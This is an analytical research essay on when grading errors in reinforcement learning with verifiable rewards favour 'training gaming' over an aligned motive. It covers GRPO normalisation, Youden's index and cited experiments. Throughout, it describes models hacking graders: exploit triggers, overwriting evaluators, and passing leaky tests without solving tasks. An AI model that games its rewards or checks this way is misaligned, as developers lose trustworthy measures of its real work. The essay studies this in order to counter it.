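# Net Selection Pressure on Training Gaming When Grading Errors Run in Both Directions

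## Which grading errors favour gaming, and which favour an aligned motive?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, the grader is usually software that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the submitted code against a set of tests. For other tasks, the grader is often a second language model. Training with a software grader is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of grader error, reports that this method now underpins most open reasoning models. The reward is typically 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several attempts at the same task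 and scores each relative to the others, usually dividing the difference by the spread of the rewards. An *episode* is one training task together with the model's attempt and the reward it receives.

The reward depends on the model's output, and two different motives can lead to the same output. An *aligned motive* is a drive to do the task as the developers intended. *Training gaming* means choosing outputs because the model predicts they will score well in training, whatever the developers intended. A model motivated this way is a *gamer*. One model can have both tendencies to some degree.

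A gamer and an aligned model receive the same reward on most tasks. If the grader is accurate and the gamer knows it, the surest way to a high score is to solve the problem, so both submit much the same program and training favours neither. Their rewards differ when the grader's verdict departs from what the developers wanted, or when the gamer is mistaken about the grader.

### The reward gap

The *reward gap* on a task is the average reward of gaming-driven attempts minus that of aligned attempts. An episode is *gaming-favouring* if the gap is positive and *aligned-favouring* if it is negative. An aligned-favouring episode is also called a *counter-divergence*.

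A small programming task with invented numbers can illustrate how the reward gap takes either sign. The task is to write a function that returns the number of days in a given month and year, and the prompt includes three tests: January 2023, April 2023 and February 2024. A gamer that expects only these three tests writes a table with three entries and passes every time. An aligned model writes a general rule and, in one attempt out of five, forgets leap years. The gamer's average reward is 1.0 and the aligned model's is 0.8, so the reward gap is +0.2.

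Now suppose the developers also run fifty hidden tests, and the gamer does not expect them. Its three-entry table scores 0. The aligned model does a little worse than before, because some of its programs treat every year divisible by four as a leap year and the hidden tests include February 1900. If the aligned model averages 0.7, the gap is −0.7.

The *net selection pressure* on gaming is the sum of the pushes from all such episodes in training, each weighted by how often the episode occurs, how large its reward gap is and how the algorithm assigns credit. Some gaps favour gaming and others favour an aligned motive, so they might cancel in practice. Developers might also deliberately add episodes that favour an aligned motive. That could weaken the gaming tendency everywhere, or it could merely teach a model that predicts its grader where to stop gaming.

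### Accepting bad work and rejecting good work

The phrase "errors in both directions" has two meanings. A grader can accept bad work (a *false positive*) or reject good work (a *false negative*). Separately, an episode can favour gaming or the aligned motive. These distinctions don't line up, so we can't assume that false positives favour gaming and false negatives favour the aligned motive. A little algebra helps to show why.

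Suppose aligned attempts at some task are correct with probability *a* and gaming attempts with probability *g*. The grader accepts good work at rate *t* and bad work at rate *f*, whichever motive produced it. Aligned attempts then earn *a·t* + (1 − *a*)·*f* on average, gaming attempts earn *g·t* + (1 − *g*)·*f*, and subtraction gives:

reward gap = (*t* − *f*) × (*g* − *a*)

The factor *t* − *f*, the acceptance rate of good work minus that of bad work, is *Youden's index*. (The same index can describe a detector of gaming, as its flag rate on gaming minus its flag rate on honest work.) As long as the index is positive, errors that affect both motives equally shrink the reward gap between them but don't reverse it. The motive that produces more correct work still gets more reward, whether the errors are mostly bad work accepted or good work rejected.

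*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that grading errors depend only on whether the answer is right. It models the grader as a noisy channel that flips the true reward at two fixed rates, one for each type of error, and shows that the expected reward is then a linear function of true correctness, with Youden's index as the slope. The paper acknowledges that real errors can also depend on content. The errors then correlate with features of the attempt other than correctness, which leaves an extra term in the training update. Motive affects training through this term, because two models with equally good mathematics can differ in phrasing, format and choice of shortcut, and a grader can respond to all of these.

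*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes a corresponding distinction between random errors, which are independent of the task and the output given the true verdict, and systematic errors, which depend on them. A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error. The errors are sorted below by whom they affect.

| What the grader does | Whose reward changes | Effect on the reward gap |
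|---|---|---|
| Accepts bad work that a gamer produced because it expected acceptance | The gamer's, upward | Favours gaming |
| Accepts bad work that came from an honest mistake | Both, about equally | Little or none |
| Rejects good work in a form that a gamer knows to avoid | The aligned model's, downward | Favours gaming |
| Rejects good work at random | Both, downward | Smaller gap, same sign |
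| Rejects good work in a form that a gamer chose on a wrong guess | The gamer's, downward | Favours the aligned motive |
| Correctly rejects an exploit that a gamer expected to work | The gamer's, downward | Favours the aligned motive |

The third row is the least intuitive, and an example from the appendix of Cai and colleagues' paper illustrates it. The problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure when each has a one-in-five chance. The answer key gives the fraction 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but both the rule-based checker and a language-model verifier rejected it. An aligned model has no particular reason to prefer the fraction unless the prompt asks for one. A gamer is thinking about what the answer key probably looks like, so it scores higher than an aligned model with equal mathematical skill.

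Training pushes models toward whatever form of answer the checker accepts. Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and planted errors in an otherwise exact checker. When the checker scored correct answers as wrong for containing a common mathematical formatting mark, the models first dropped the mark and then learned the arithmetic. Their final reward was close to that from training without the planted errors. In a harsher version, the checker rejected correct answers in English, and Gupta and Joshi report that the model avoided the penalty by answering in Chinese.

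None of this establishes a motive. Ordinary trial and error can remove a formatting mark without the model representing the checker, and these models had only 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The experiment does suggest that the advantage in the third row may be short-lived where the accepted form is easy to find. Once reinforcement has trained the models so that every attempt uses that form, a gaming model gains nothing by anticipating it, and the advantage disappears. Asking for a fraction in the prompt would end it sooner. The advantage should last longer where the grader's quirks differ from task to task, because no single habit covers them all and a model has to predict the grader each time.

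False positives can do much more damage, though again this depends on which models can trigger them. In the same arithmetic experiments, a checker that accepted any output containing the word "python" reduced true accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The model had learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. Language-model judges have similar flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which single symbols and stock reasoning openers raised Llama-3-70B's rate of wrongly accepted answers to 80.6%. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge with this flaw, 94.26% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A gamer that knew of the flaw would have exploited it from the start.

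Other false positives reward honest but incorrect attempts. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small code models on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and then audited every wrong program the tests accepted. These programs looked like honest attempts, such as a leap-year rule that overlooks 1900. Their share was at its long-run level from the first steps of training and did not grow over 400 steps, and the untrained base models already produced the same outputs. The grader accepted a great deal of bad work but, as far as the evidence shows, did not favour gaming. However, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so this may partly reflect their limited ability to game the tests.

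### When the aligned motive scores higher

The simplest way for a gamer to lose is to mispredict the grader. It might write an answer as a fraction because it expects a literal comparison with the answer key, when the checker on this task parses only decimals. It might also pad a correct proof with phrases it expects a judge to reward, and exceed a length limit. In both cases the grader rejects the gamer's correct work because of a choice that the aligned model had no reason to make.

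A hidden check can also catch the gamer, as in the calendar example. The gamer expected the grader to make an error, but the developers had fixed the flaw and the grader made none. Episodes that favour the aligned motive are therefore hard to count from studies of grader accuracy, where many of them would appear as correct verdicts. An *audit*, an additional check that reveals whether an accepted answer was correct, has the same effect as a hidden check if the developers let its result change the reward.

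A model that tries to game its grader can be right that a weakness exists and still fail to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe a pattern found by Wu and Tang in settings where a model can overwrite its own evaluator: early attempts fail, the model retreats to legitimate work, and later attempts succeed. Gaming presumably earned less reward than legitimate work during the retreat. But in one of those runs, on Phi-4-mini, 99.9% of attempts eventually hacked the evaluator and only 1.2% solved the task. An exploit can also work too rarely to be worth learning. Egashira and colleagues found that a planted trigger went unexploited when it produced a reward only half the time.

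Finally, training runs cap the length of an attempt (640 tokens, or a few hundred words, in Zhang's runs), so a gaming model has fewer tokens left for the program after thinking about the grader. If gaming attempts are correct less often as a result, *g* falls below *a* in the formula above and the gap turns negative even with a perfect grader. The size of this effect is unclear, and it could be trivial for a model that settles on "this one looks properly tested" in a few words.

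All four cases arise only when the gamer is wrong, unlucky or slow. A *calibrated gamer*, whose predictions of the grader are right on average given what it can observe, would not encounter them often.

### How often graders err in mathematics and code

In mathematics, rule-based checkers reject correct answers far more often than they accept wrong ones. Across the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept on average only 86 to 93% of correct answers. On general-science questions, the share of correct answers accepted dropped to between 35 and 58%.

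The most detailed count of false negatives, or correct answers marked wrong, comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which had two language models re-examine about 226,000 answers that a popular mathematics checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of these answers correct, and a manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not of all correct answers. During training, false negatives made up about 20% of attempts on average. Early in training, the checker found no correct attempt on half of the tasks, whereas the re-examination put the true figure at 35%. On the 15% of tasks that make up the difference, at least one attempt was correct but none was rewarded, so an attempt in the accepted form would have been the only one to earn a reward. Differences in language were the most common cause of false negatives, followed by formatting and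 notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) avoids the need to judge answers by rewriting a reference answer in ways that preserve its meaning, so every rejection is a false negative. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. This wide range suggests that how many of an aligned model's correct answers are rejected depends heavily on software settings that nobody chose with motives in mind.

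Language-model judges, unlike rule-based checkers, tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. On 500 answers to problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, Cai and colleagues recorded 52 false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker. A language-model judge made more errors of both kinds, with 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. These counts are out of all 500 answers, so the false-negative rates among correct answers and the judge's false-positive rate among wrong answers are higher. In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict script rejected a correct function because of the box around it, while OpenAI's o3, acting as judge, gave credit for sets that contained only part of the solution. However, Gupta and Joshi mention one reward model with the opposite tendency, which accepted just 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected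 39.2% of correct ones.

Tests for code mostly err by accepting bad work. Zhang cites an audit by Rajan of two collections of software-repair tasks, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The higher figure comes from an attacker that kept trying until something passed, so it is a fair proxy for how often a gamer could find an exploitable error. Zhang's own audit better reflects accidental errors. It covered 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed a larger suite, and it confirmed that 47.57% of them were wrong. The larger suite also has faults, so counting every disagreement between the two suites overstates the number of bad programs accepted.

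Stricter tests tend to reduce false positives but increase false negatives. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), additional tests cut the false-positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the pass rate of solutions labelled correct also fell, from 100% to 80.52%. If the false-positive rate covers incorrect solutions only, Youden's index fell only slightly, from about 0.80 to 0.78, yet the effect on gaming and aligned motives could have changed a lot. The new tests may have blocked an exploit that only a gamer would use, or they may have begun to fail honest programs for running slowly. Repairs can also make a grader far too strict. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

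These figures count errors by type, and no one has sorted them by motive. For each of their 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi recorded the grader, the origin, direction and structure of its errors, and the effect on training. They did not record whether an attempt came from gaming or from an honest try. At best, the counts support a rough guess about where gaming-favouring episodes are likely to be common: mathematics checkers with unpredictable formats, judges that simple triggers can fool, and code tests that a determined search can beat. Neither field has a comparable count for aligned-favouring episodes.

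## How much of one kind of error does it take to cancel the other?

The simplest case is a model with a single gaming tendency that is equally strong in every episode. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is gaming-driven. If training can change only *p*, then *p* rises when gaming-driven attempts receive more reward on average than aligned ones across the mix of tasks, and falls when they receive less.

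### The break-even condition

Training changes *p*, the probability of gaming, by adjusting numbers inside the model that determine it. The natural stand-in for these numbers is the log-odds of gaming, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A *z* of 0 means a 50% chance of gaming, and a *z* of −4.6 means about 1%.

Suppose that on one type of task gaming-driven attempts earn *G* on average and aligned attempts earn *A*. The model's average reward is *p·G* + (1 − *p*)·*A*, so it changes with *p* at the rate *G* − *A*, which is the reward gap. A small step in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times that step. Plain policy gradient, the most basic method in this family, moves *z* in proportion to the effect of *z* on average reward, which is the product of these two quantities. Adding up over all types of task gives:

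d*z*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*) × sum of (frequency × reward gap)

Here *t* is training time, and the formula omits the learning rate, which only sets the overall speed. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is never negative, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of the sum. The two kinds of episode cancel when frequency times gap has the same magnitude for both.

Suppose 5% of episodes favour gaming with a gap of +0.8, 40% favour the aligned motive with a gap of −0.1, and the other 55% have no gap. The contributions to the average gap are 0.05 × 0.8 = +0.04 and 0.40 × (−0.1) = −0.04, so they cancel. Because the gap is eight times as large in the episodes that favour gaming, it takes eight episodes that favour the aligned motive to offset each one.

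If errors that favour gaming and errors that favour aligned behaviour exactly balance, training leaves the tendency to game unchanged, apart from some random drift. For example, if gaming drove 30% of attempts before training, it still drives about 30% afterwards. To reduce gaming, the errors that favour aligned behaviour have to outweigh those that favour gaming.

The balance is also easy to upset because it is the difference between two products that developers can only estimate. If the true share of gaming-favouring episodes is 6% instead of 5%, the net pressure is +0.008 and the tendency to game grows. The gaps also change during training. An exploit that always passes has a gap of +0.8 on problems that the model solves honestly one time in five. Once honest attempts succeed nine times in ten, the gap is only +0.1, and the exploit's contribution falls from 0.04 to 0.005. This fits Gupta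 and Joshi's account of the models that could overwrite their own evaluator, in which hacking came back most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes a rare tendency change very slowly. It is about 0.01 when *p* is 1%, compared with 0.25 when *p* is 50%. Under constant pressure towards gaming, the climb from 1% to 2% takes nearly half the time needed to get from 1% to 50%. A short training run could therefore show almost no gaming even though the net pressure favours it. For the same reason, episodes that favour aligned behaviour do little to reduce a gaming tendency that is already rare.

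A tendency at exactly zero stays at zero, but earlier training can raise it above zero. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which six models first learned from worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models without those examples also learned to hack, but their real performance only stalled. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the starting level matters as well as the balance of rewards.

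This formula applies to plain policy gradient when the model has a single tendency to game across all tasks. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which changes the weights, and a model may game on some kinds of task and not others.

### Right and wrong answers as competing populations

The closest published theory, in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), concerns right and wrong answers, not motives. It treats each problem as a choice among a modest number of recurring approaches, some correct and some incorrect. In the theory, training makes approaches with above-average reward more common and the others less common.

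Biologists model natural selection with the same mathematics, which they call *replicator dynamics*. Each type in a population has a fitness, and its share grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population average. If a type makes up 10% of the population and its fitness is 0.7 when the average is 0.5, its share initially grows by 0.2 × 10%, or 2 percentage points per unit of time. In the theory, the types are ways of solving the problem, and their fitness comes from the reward.

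Let *b* be the share of wrong answers to one problem and *J* the grader's Youden's index. In the simplest version, with one right and one wrong type, the law of motion is:

d*b*/d*t* = −(*J*/*σ*) × *b*²(1 − *b*)²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards on that problem, which GRPO divides by. The rest is the break-even formula. Wrong answers get *J* less reward than right ones on average, so their "reward gap" is −*J*. One factor of *b*(1 − *b*) comes from the update to the log-odds, and the other converts the change in log-odds back into a change in share.

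Wrong answers die out if the index *J* is positive and replace right answers if it is negative. If *J* is zero, the grader accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so their proportions change only by chance.

False positives and false negatives do not cancel in this theory; only episodes with opposite reward gaps can. The index is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, so both kinds of error lower it. If a grader that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers also starts wrongly rejecting 30% of good ones, its index falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

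When the index is positive, noise slows training but does not change the end result, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate." With an index of 0.5, training should need roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader to reach the same accuracy.

This changes if the developers use a KL penalty, a common method that penalises the model for drifting from a reference version of itself, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the share of wrong answers then settles where the reward and the penalty balance each other. With an index of zero, the share returns to the reference model's level. The same reasoning should apply to a gaming tendency. A slight imbalance between the two kinds of episode would shift the tendency by a limited amount, whereas without the penalty it would keep growing for as long as the imbalance lasted.

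### Testing the sign change

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The model trained on 10,239 Python problems. For each attempt, they ran the problem's tests and then flipped the result at random, with one fixed probability for correct programs and another for incorrect ones. They trained for 1,410 steps, repeated every condition five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these on its first attempt.

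| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Youden's index | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The effect changes sign where the theory predicts. Even a very poor grader, with an index of 0.3, improved the model, while a grader slightly worse than chance destroyed its ability.

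The theory fits the speeds less well. It predicts that accuracy changes at a speed roughly proportional to the size of the index, so accuracy should have fallen slowly at −0.1. Instead, it fell almost to zero in the same number of steps that it took to rise two or three points at +0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero. That would add more false negatives and push the real index below −0.1.

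In the two rows with an index of 0.3, false positives also do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their results on the final approach to full accuracy, but those results imply the opposite, because the approach is fastest when the grader makes no false negatives. The division by *σ* is a better explanation. At 13% accuracy, a grader that rejects 70% of correct programs and accepts no wrong ones rewards only about 4% of attempts, so *σ* is small and dividing by it magnifies the signal. If we treat every problem as equally hard, the law of motion predicts that training with this grader is initially a little over twice as fast as with the one that makes only false positives. The actual gains were 3.2 points with this grader and 1.8 with the other.

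The experiment is weaker evidence for "rate, not fate" because accuracy was still rising in the noisy runs when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where it would have ended. Gupta and Joshi collect mixed results. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped, even though the index was still 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts only slower learning.

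Training can still change a model's behavior when the index is zero. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on the same benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi report three competing explanations. One is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update strengthens habits the model already has. If so, GRPO could amplify a gaming tendency that was already common, even when the rewards balance exactly. No one seems to have tested this for gaming.

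### An exploit inside a good grader

The theory assumes that a grader treats all wrong answers to a problem alike. If so, when the index is positive, the remaining wrong answers become equally common over time, because the most common ones decline fastest. An exploit breaks this assumption because it is a wrong answer that the grader accepts far more often than others.

A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones has an index of 0.8. If all the accepted incorrect answers come from one exploit, which makes up a tenth of incorrect answers and always passes, then correct answers earn 0.9 on average, the exploit earns 1.0 and ordinary mistakes earn nothing. If half of all answers are correct at the start, the standard replicator equation gives the following course.

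| Stage | Correct | Exploit | Ordinary mistakes | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy at its highest | 85% | 13% | 1.5% | 0.00 |
| Exploit draws level | 50% | 50% | almost none | −0.10 |
| Later still | 9% | 91% | almost none | −0.10 |

At first, correct answers and the exploit both grow at the expense of ordinary mistakes, and accuracy climbs from 50% to 85%. As ordinary mistakes disappear, the exploit makes up more of the remaining wrong answers, so the share of wrong answers the grader accepts rises from 10% towards 100%. The index reaches zero exactly when accuracy peaks. After that, the exploit displaces correct answers, because the grader accepts the exploit 100% of the time and correct answers only 90% of the time.

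The law of motion is still correct at every moment in this example, provided it uses the current index. Rad and colleagues allow for acceptance rates that change with the model, but their experiment held them fixed. It would be a mistake to treat an index measured once, before training, as a forecast. Plain policy gradient leads to the same outcome more slowly, because the model seldom samples a rare exploit, and correct answers can gain a large lead in the meantime.

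The comparison between motives is even less favourable than 0.9 against 1.0, because some honest attempts fail. If 60% of aligned attempts are correct and this grader rejects all the honest mistakes, aligned attempts earn 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 on average. A gamer that knows the exploit earns 1.0, so the reward gap is +0.46 even though the grader's index is 0.8. The formula (*t* − *f*) × (*g* − *a*) would give a negative gap here, since the exploit is never correct, but it holds only if the grader accepts both motives' incorrect work equally often.

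Egashira and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their arithmetic experiments. Both of their main models began with a reward of about 0.2, so a trigger that always earned a reward had an initial advantage of about 0.8 over an ordinary attempt. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong sums within a certain range of the true value. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and progress stalled. The researchers then halved the range to cover errors on only one side of the true value. The new checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers and had a better index at the start, but training ended with worse results, especially for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, possibly because the one-sided range rewarded the model for consistently over- or underestimating.

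Egashira and colleagues also planted many different three-token phrases as triggers, one per training run, to find out which did damage. The outcome depended on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be right or wrong. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with wrong answers and to a plateau if they went with right ones. The single word "Certainly" also led to a plateau, with one model levelling off at 64.3% accuracy. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers mostly faded away and did no harm.

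That last finding limits the pessimistic example above, because a model may never learn to use an available exploit in training, even one that would raise its reward. But the checker in those runs accepted every correct answer, so a trigger could at best score the same as correct work. The models also found triggers by accident. A gamer that reasons about its grader might use an exploit deliberately from the start, in which case the exploit would not be rare.

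Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index captures this kind of systematic error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that expected reward depends on total acceptance, not on how much of it comes from correct answers or hacks, so acceptance and the hacked share can rise together. According to Gupta and Joshi, no equivalent of Rad and colleagues' theory exists yet for exploitable errors.

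### What happened with naturally leaky tests

The errors in all of these experiments were artificial. Zhang's study of small code models instead used false positives already present in a public collection of tests. Zhang preregistered the study, committing to the main analyses and the criteria for judging them before seeing the relevant data.

Zhang compared two training runs that differed only in their tests. Both used GRPO on the same 250 tasks from MBPP, with eight attempts per task at each step. One run rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed a separate, much larger set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and in three model families (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B). Neither run used a KL penalty to keep the models close to their starting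 behavior. The false-positive share was the fraction of rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests.

After 400 steps, the Qwen model trained on the leaky tests had collected 8.37 percentage points more training reward than the one trained on the stricter tests, but its accuracy on new problems was only 0.20 points lower. The 90% interval for this gap was −0.42 to +0.74 points, and Zhang had decided in advance to count any gap reliably below 1.5 points as benign.

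In the Qwen runs, the false-positive share averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from no trend. The share was also flat in the Llama runs and fell slightly in the DeepSeek runs. Zhang then ran two of the families for 800 steps with three new seeds each and again found no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly firm, but the Llama result is inconclusive. The Llama runs were so noisy that a rise of about four points over the full run would have gone undetected roughly 63% of the time.

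Zhang places these tests well inside the positive-index region, where Rad and colleagues predict that wrong answers eventually disappear. Only the DeepSeek runs moved in that direction. The other two may have been too short, but the consistency of the errors could also explain the result. The original tests give a particular wrong program the same reward every time, and that reward equals what a correct program earns. When both programs appear among the eight attempts at one task, training makes both more likely relative to failed programs and leaves the ratio between them roughly unchanged.

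In some groups, every program that passed was a false positive, so all of the positive reinforcement went to programs that failed the larger test set. In the Qwen runs, this happened in 11.9% of the groups of eight in which at least one program passed. The figures for the other two families were 13.7% and 13.9%. A tendency to exploit the tests would have had the best chance of growing in these groups, but it still didn't appear.

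The leaked reward was concentrated in a minority of tasks. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from each untrained model and checked how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. For the Qwen model, this check found that 77 of the 250 tasks were leaky. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Across tasks, leakiness measured before training had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false-positive share during training. The 18 worst sets of tests accounted for about half of all false positives.

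Rad and colleagues' law applies to one problem at a time, so a comfortably positive average index for the whole collection can hide problems whose tests barely separate right from wrong. In an exploratory analysis, the Qwen model trained on the leaky tests did 1.60 points worse than its counterpart on new problems that the check had marked as leaky. In the DeepSeek family, the model trained on the leaky tests did about 1.4 points better, so this is at most a hint of damage on such problems.

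The study is mildly reassuring about gaming. A targeted search of the rewarded programs found no signs of deliberate hacking, but Zhang makes no claim beyond very small models and very short problems. A stronger model could exploit the same weak tests.

Suppose a gamer learned to pass the 18 worst sets of tests without solving the tasks, and so earned 0.8 more than an honest attempt on each. To break even, gaming would have to earn 0.1 less than an honest attempt on 144 of the other 232 tasks. Repairing the 18 sets would probably be easier, although some of them rank among the worst only because the larger test set wrongly rejects correct programs. The number of wrong programs that pass is also hard to estimate. Zhang's figure for the false positives that were really wrong programs fell from 68.84% to 47.57% as the rules for excluding faulty tests improved. An error of that size in either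 half of the sum would be enough to reverse the sign of a net pressure that looked balanced.

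## How does the training algorithm weigh rare large gaps against frequent small ones?

Plain policy gradient weighs each episode by the size of its reward gap, so one gap of 0.8 offsets eight gaps of 0.1. GRPO does not keep these proportions. It computes an *advantage* for each attempt, which sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages that attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

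If one of eight attempts at a task passes, the group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The passing attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failing one gets −0.38. If four of the eight pass, the advantages are +1 and −1.

### What the division does to a reward gap

Suppose that gaming drives a share *p* of the attempts at some type of task, and that the reward gap is *g*. Rewards also vary for reasons unrelated to motive, such as slips in arithmetic. Let *s* be the standard deviation of this other variation, and assume it is the same for both motives. In a large group, the variance of the rewards is then *s*² + *g*²*p*(1 − *p*), where the second term comes from the gap itself. GRPO divides the gap by the square root of this variance:

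weight = *g* / √(*s*² + *g*²*p*(1 − *p*))

When the gap is small, the weight is roughly *g*/*s*, so it grows in proportion to the gap. When the gap is large, it raises the denominator as well as the numerator, so the weight levels off at 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 3.33 when *p* is 0.1.

The two mixes below use invented numbers, both with *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.3. The first is the mix that balanced exactly under plain policy gradient. In the second, developers catch gaming in 1% of episodes and punish it so heavily that the gap is −10, while half of all episodes slightly favour gaming.

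| Mix | Share of episodes | Reward gap | Share × gap | Share × GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | +0.8 | +0.040 | +0.104 |
| First | 40% | −0.1 | −0.040 | −0.133 |
| **First, net** | | | **0** | **−0.029** |
| Second | 1% | −10 | −0.100 | −0.033 |
| Second | 50% | +0.1 | +0.050 | +0.166 |
| **Second, net** | | | **−0.050** | **+0.133** |

In the first mix, the division reduces the influence of the large gap relative to the small ones, which shifts training against gaming. In the second mix, the same effect reverses the sign of the net pressure. Developers who added up the raw rewards would conclude that their penalty was big enough, but training would make gaming more common.

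Increasing the penalty barely helps, because a gap of −2 already gets about 90% of the maximum weight. Even if the gap in the punished episodes were −100, their contribution would be only about −0.033. To offset the small gaps in the second mix, the developers would have to make the punished episodes about five times as common.

With pass/fail rewards, no gap can exceed 1, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can tilt training towards gaming instead. Suppose again that gaming drives a tenth of attempts. On a task that no honest attempt solves, an exploit that always passes has a gap of +1 and a weight of 3.33. On a task that honest attempts solve half the time and gaming attempts never pass, the gap is −0.5 and the weight is about −1. Two tasks of the second type offset one of the first in raw reward, but more than three are needed under GRPO.

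GRPO gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks because it divides by the standard deviation of a task's rewards, which is smallest on those tasks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this "question-level difficulty bias" in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Using the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick (2026) estimated in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the division raised the share of the training signal coming from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

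### Small preferences at full strength

The division has its largest effect when nothing else varies within a group (*s* = 0). The size of the gap then cancels out of the formula and only its sign remains, so a gap of 0.001 has the same weight as a gap of 10.

*ViRA* (2026), a paper on training models to inspect high-resolution images, describes a case where 12 attempts earn the same reward, except that one receives a tiny penalty. That attempt gets an advantage of −3.32, however small the penalty is. A plainly wrong answer gets only −1 when half the answers in its group are correct.

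This matters most when the grader gives scores on a scale, as many language-model judges do. Suppose a judge slightly prefers confident phrasing, and all eight attempts at an easy task are correct. If only one attempt uses that phrasing and so scores slightly higher, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would the only correct answer among eight. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies recommendation models, points out that such a small difference may be measurement noise. The advantages are then just as large, but their signs are random. Noise should average out over many tasks, but a consistent preference that a gamer can predict would not.

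The same property makes small penalties hard to tune. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses language-model agents that earn a small extra reward for predicting the results of their own actions. In groups where every attempt fails the main task, that extra reward may be the main source of variation. Its coefficient then cancels, so halving it leaves the advantages almost unchanged. By the same reasoning, a mild penalty for gaming could dominate the update in one group and barely affect it in another, depending on how much the other rewards vary.

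An experiment in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) suggests that the division affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. The reward included a bonus for diverse answers. With four attempts per group, the theory predicted that training would settle on a mix of two answers, with one answer's share at 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the division settled at 0.695. The experiment did not test gaming, but it supports the claim that normalisation can change the balance between two competing behaviours.

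### Variants that keep the proportions

Liu and colleagues proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean but skips the division, so the weights are again the raw reward gaps. In the illustrations, the first mix returns to an exact balance and the second to a net pressure of −0.05 against gaming.

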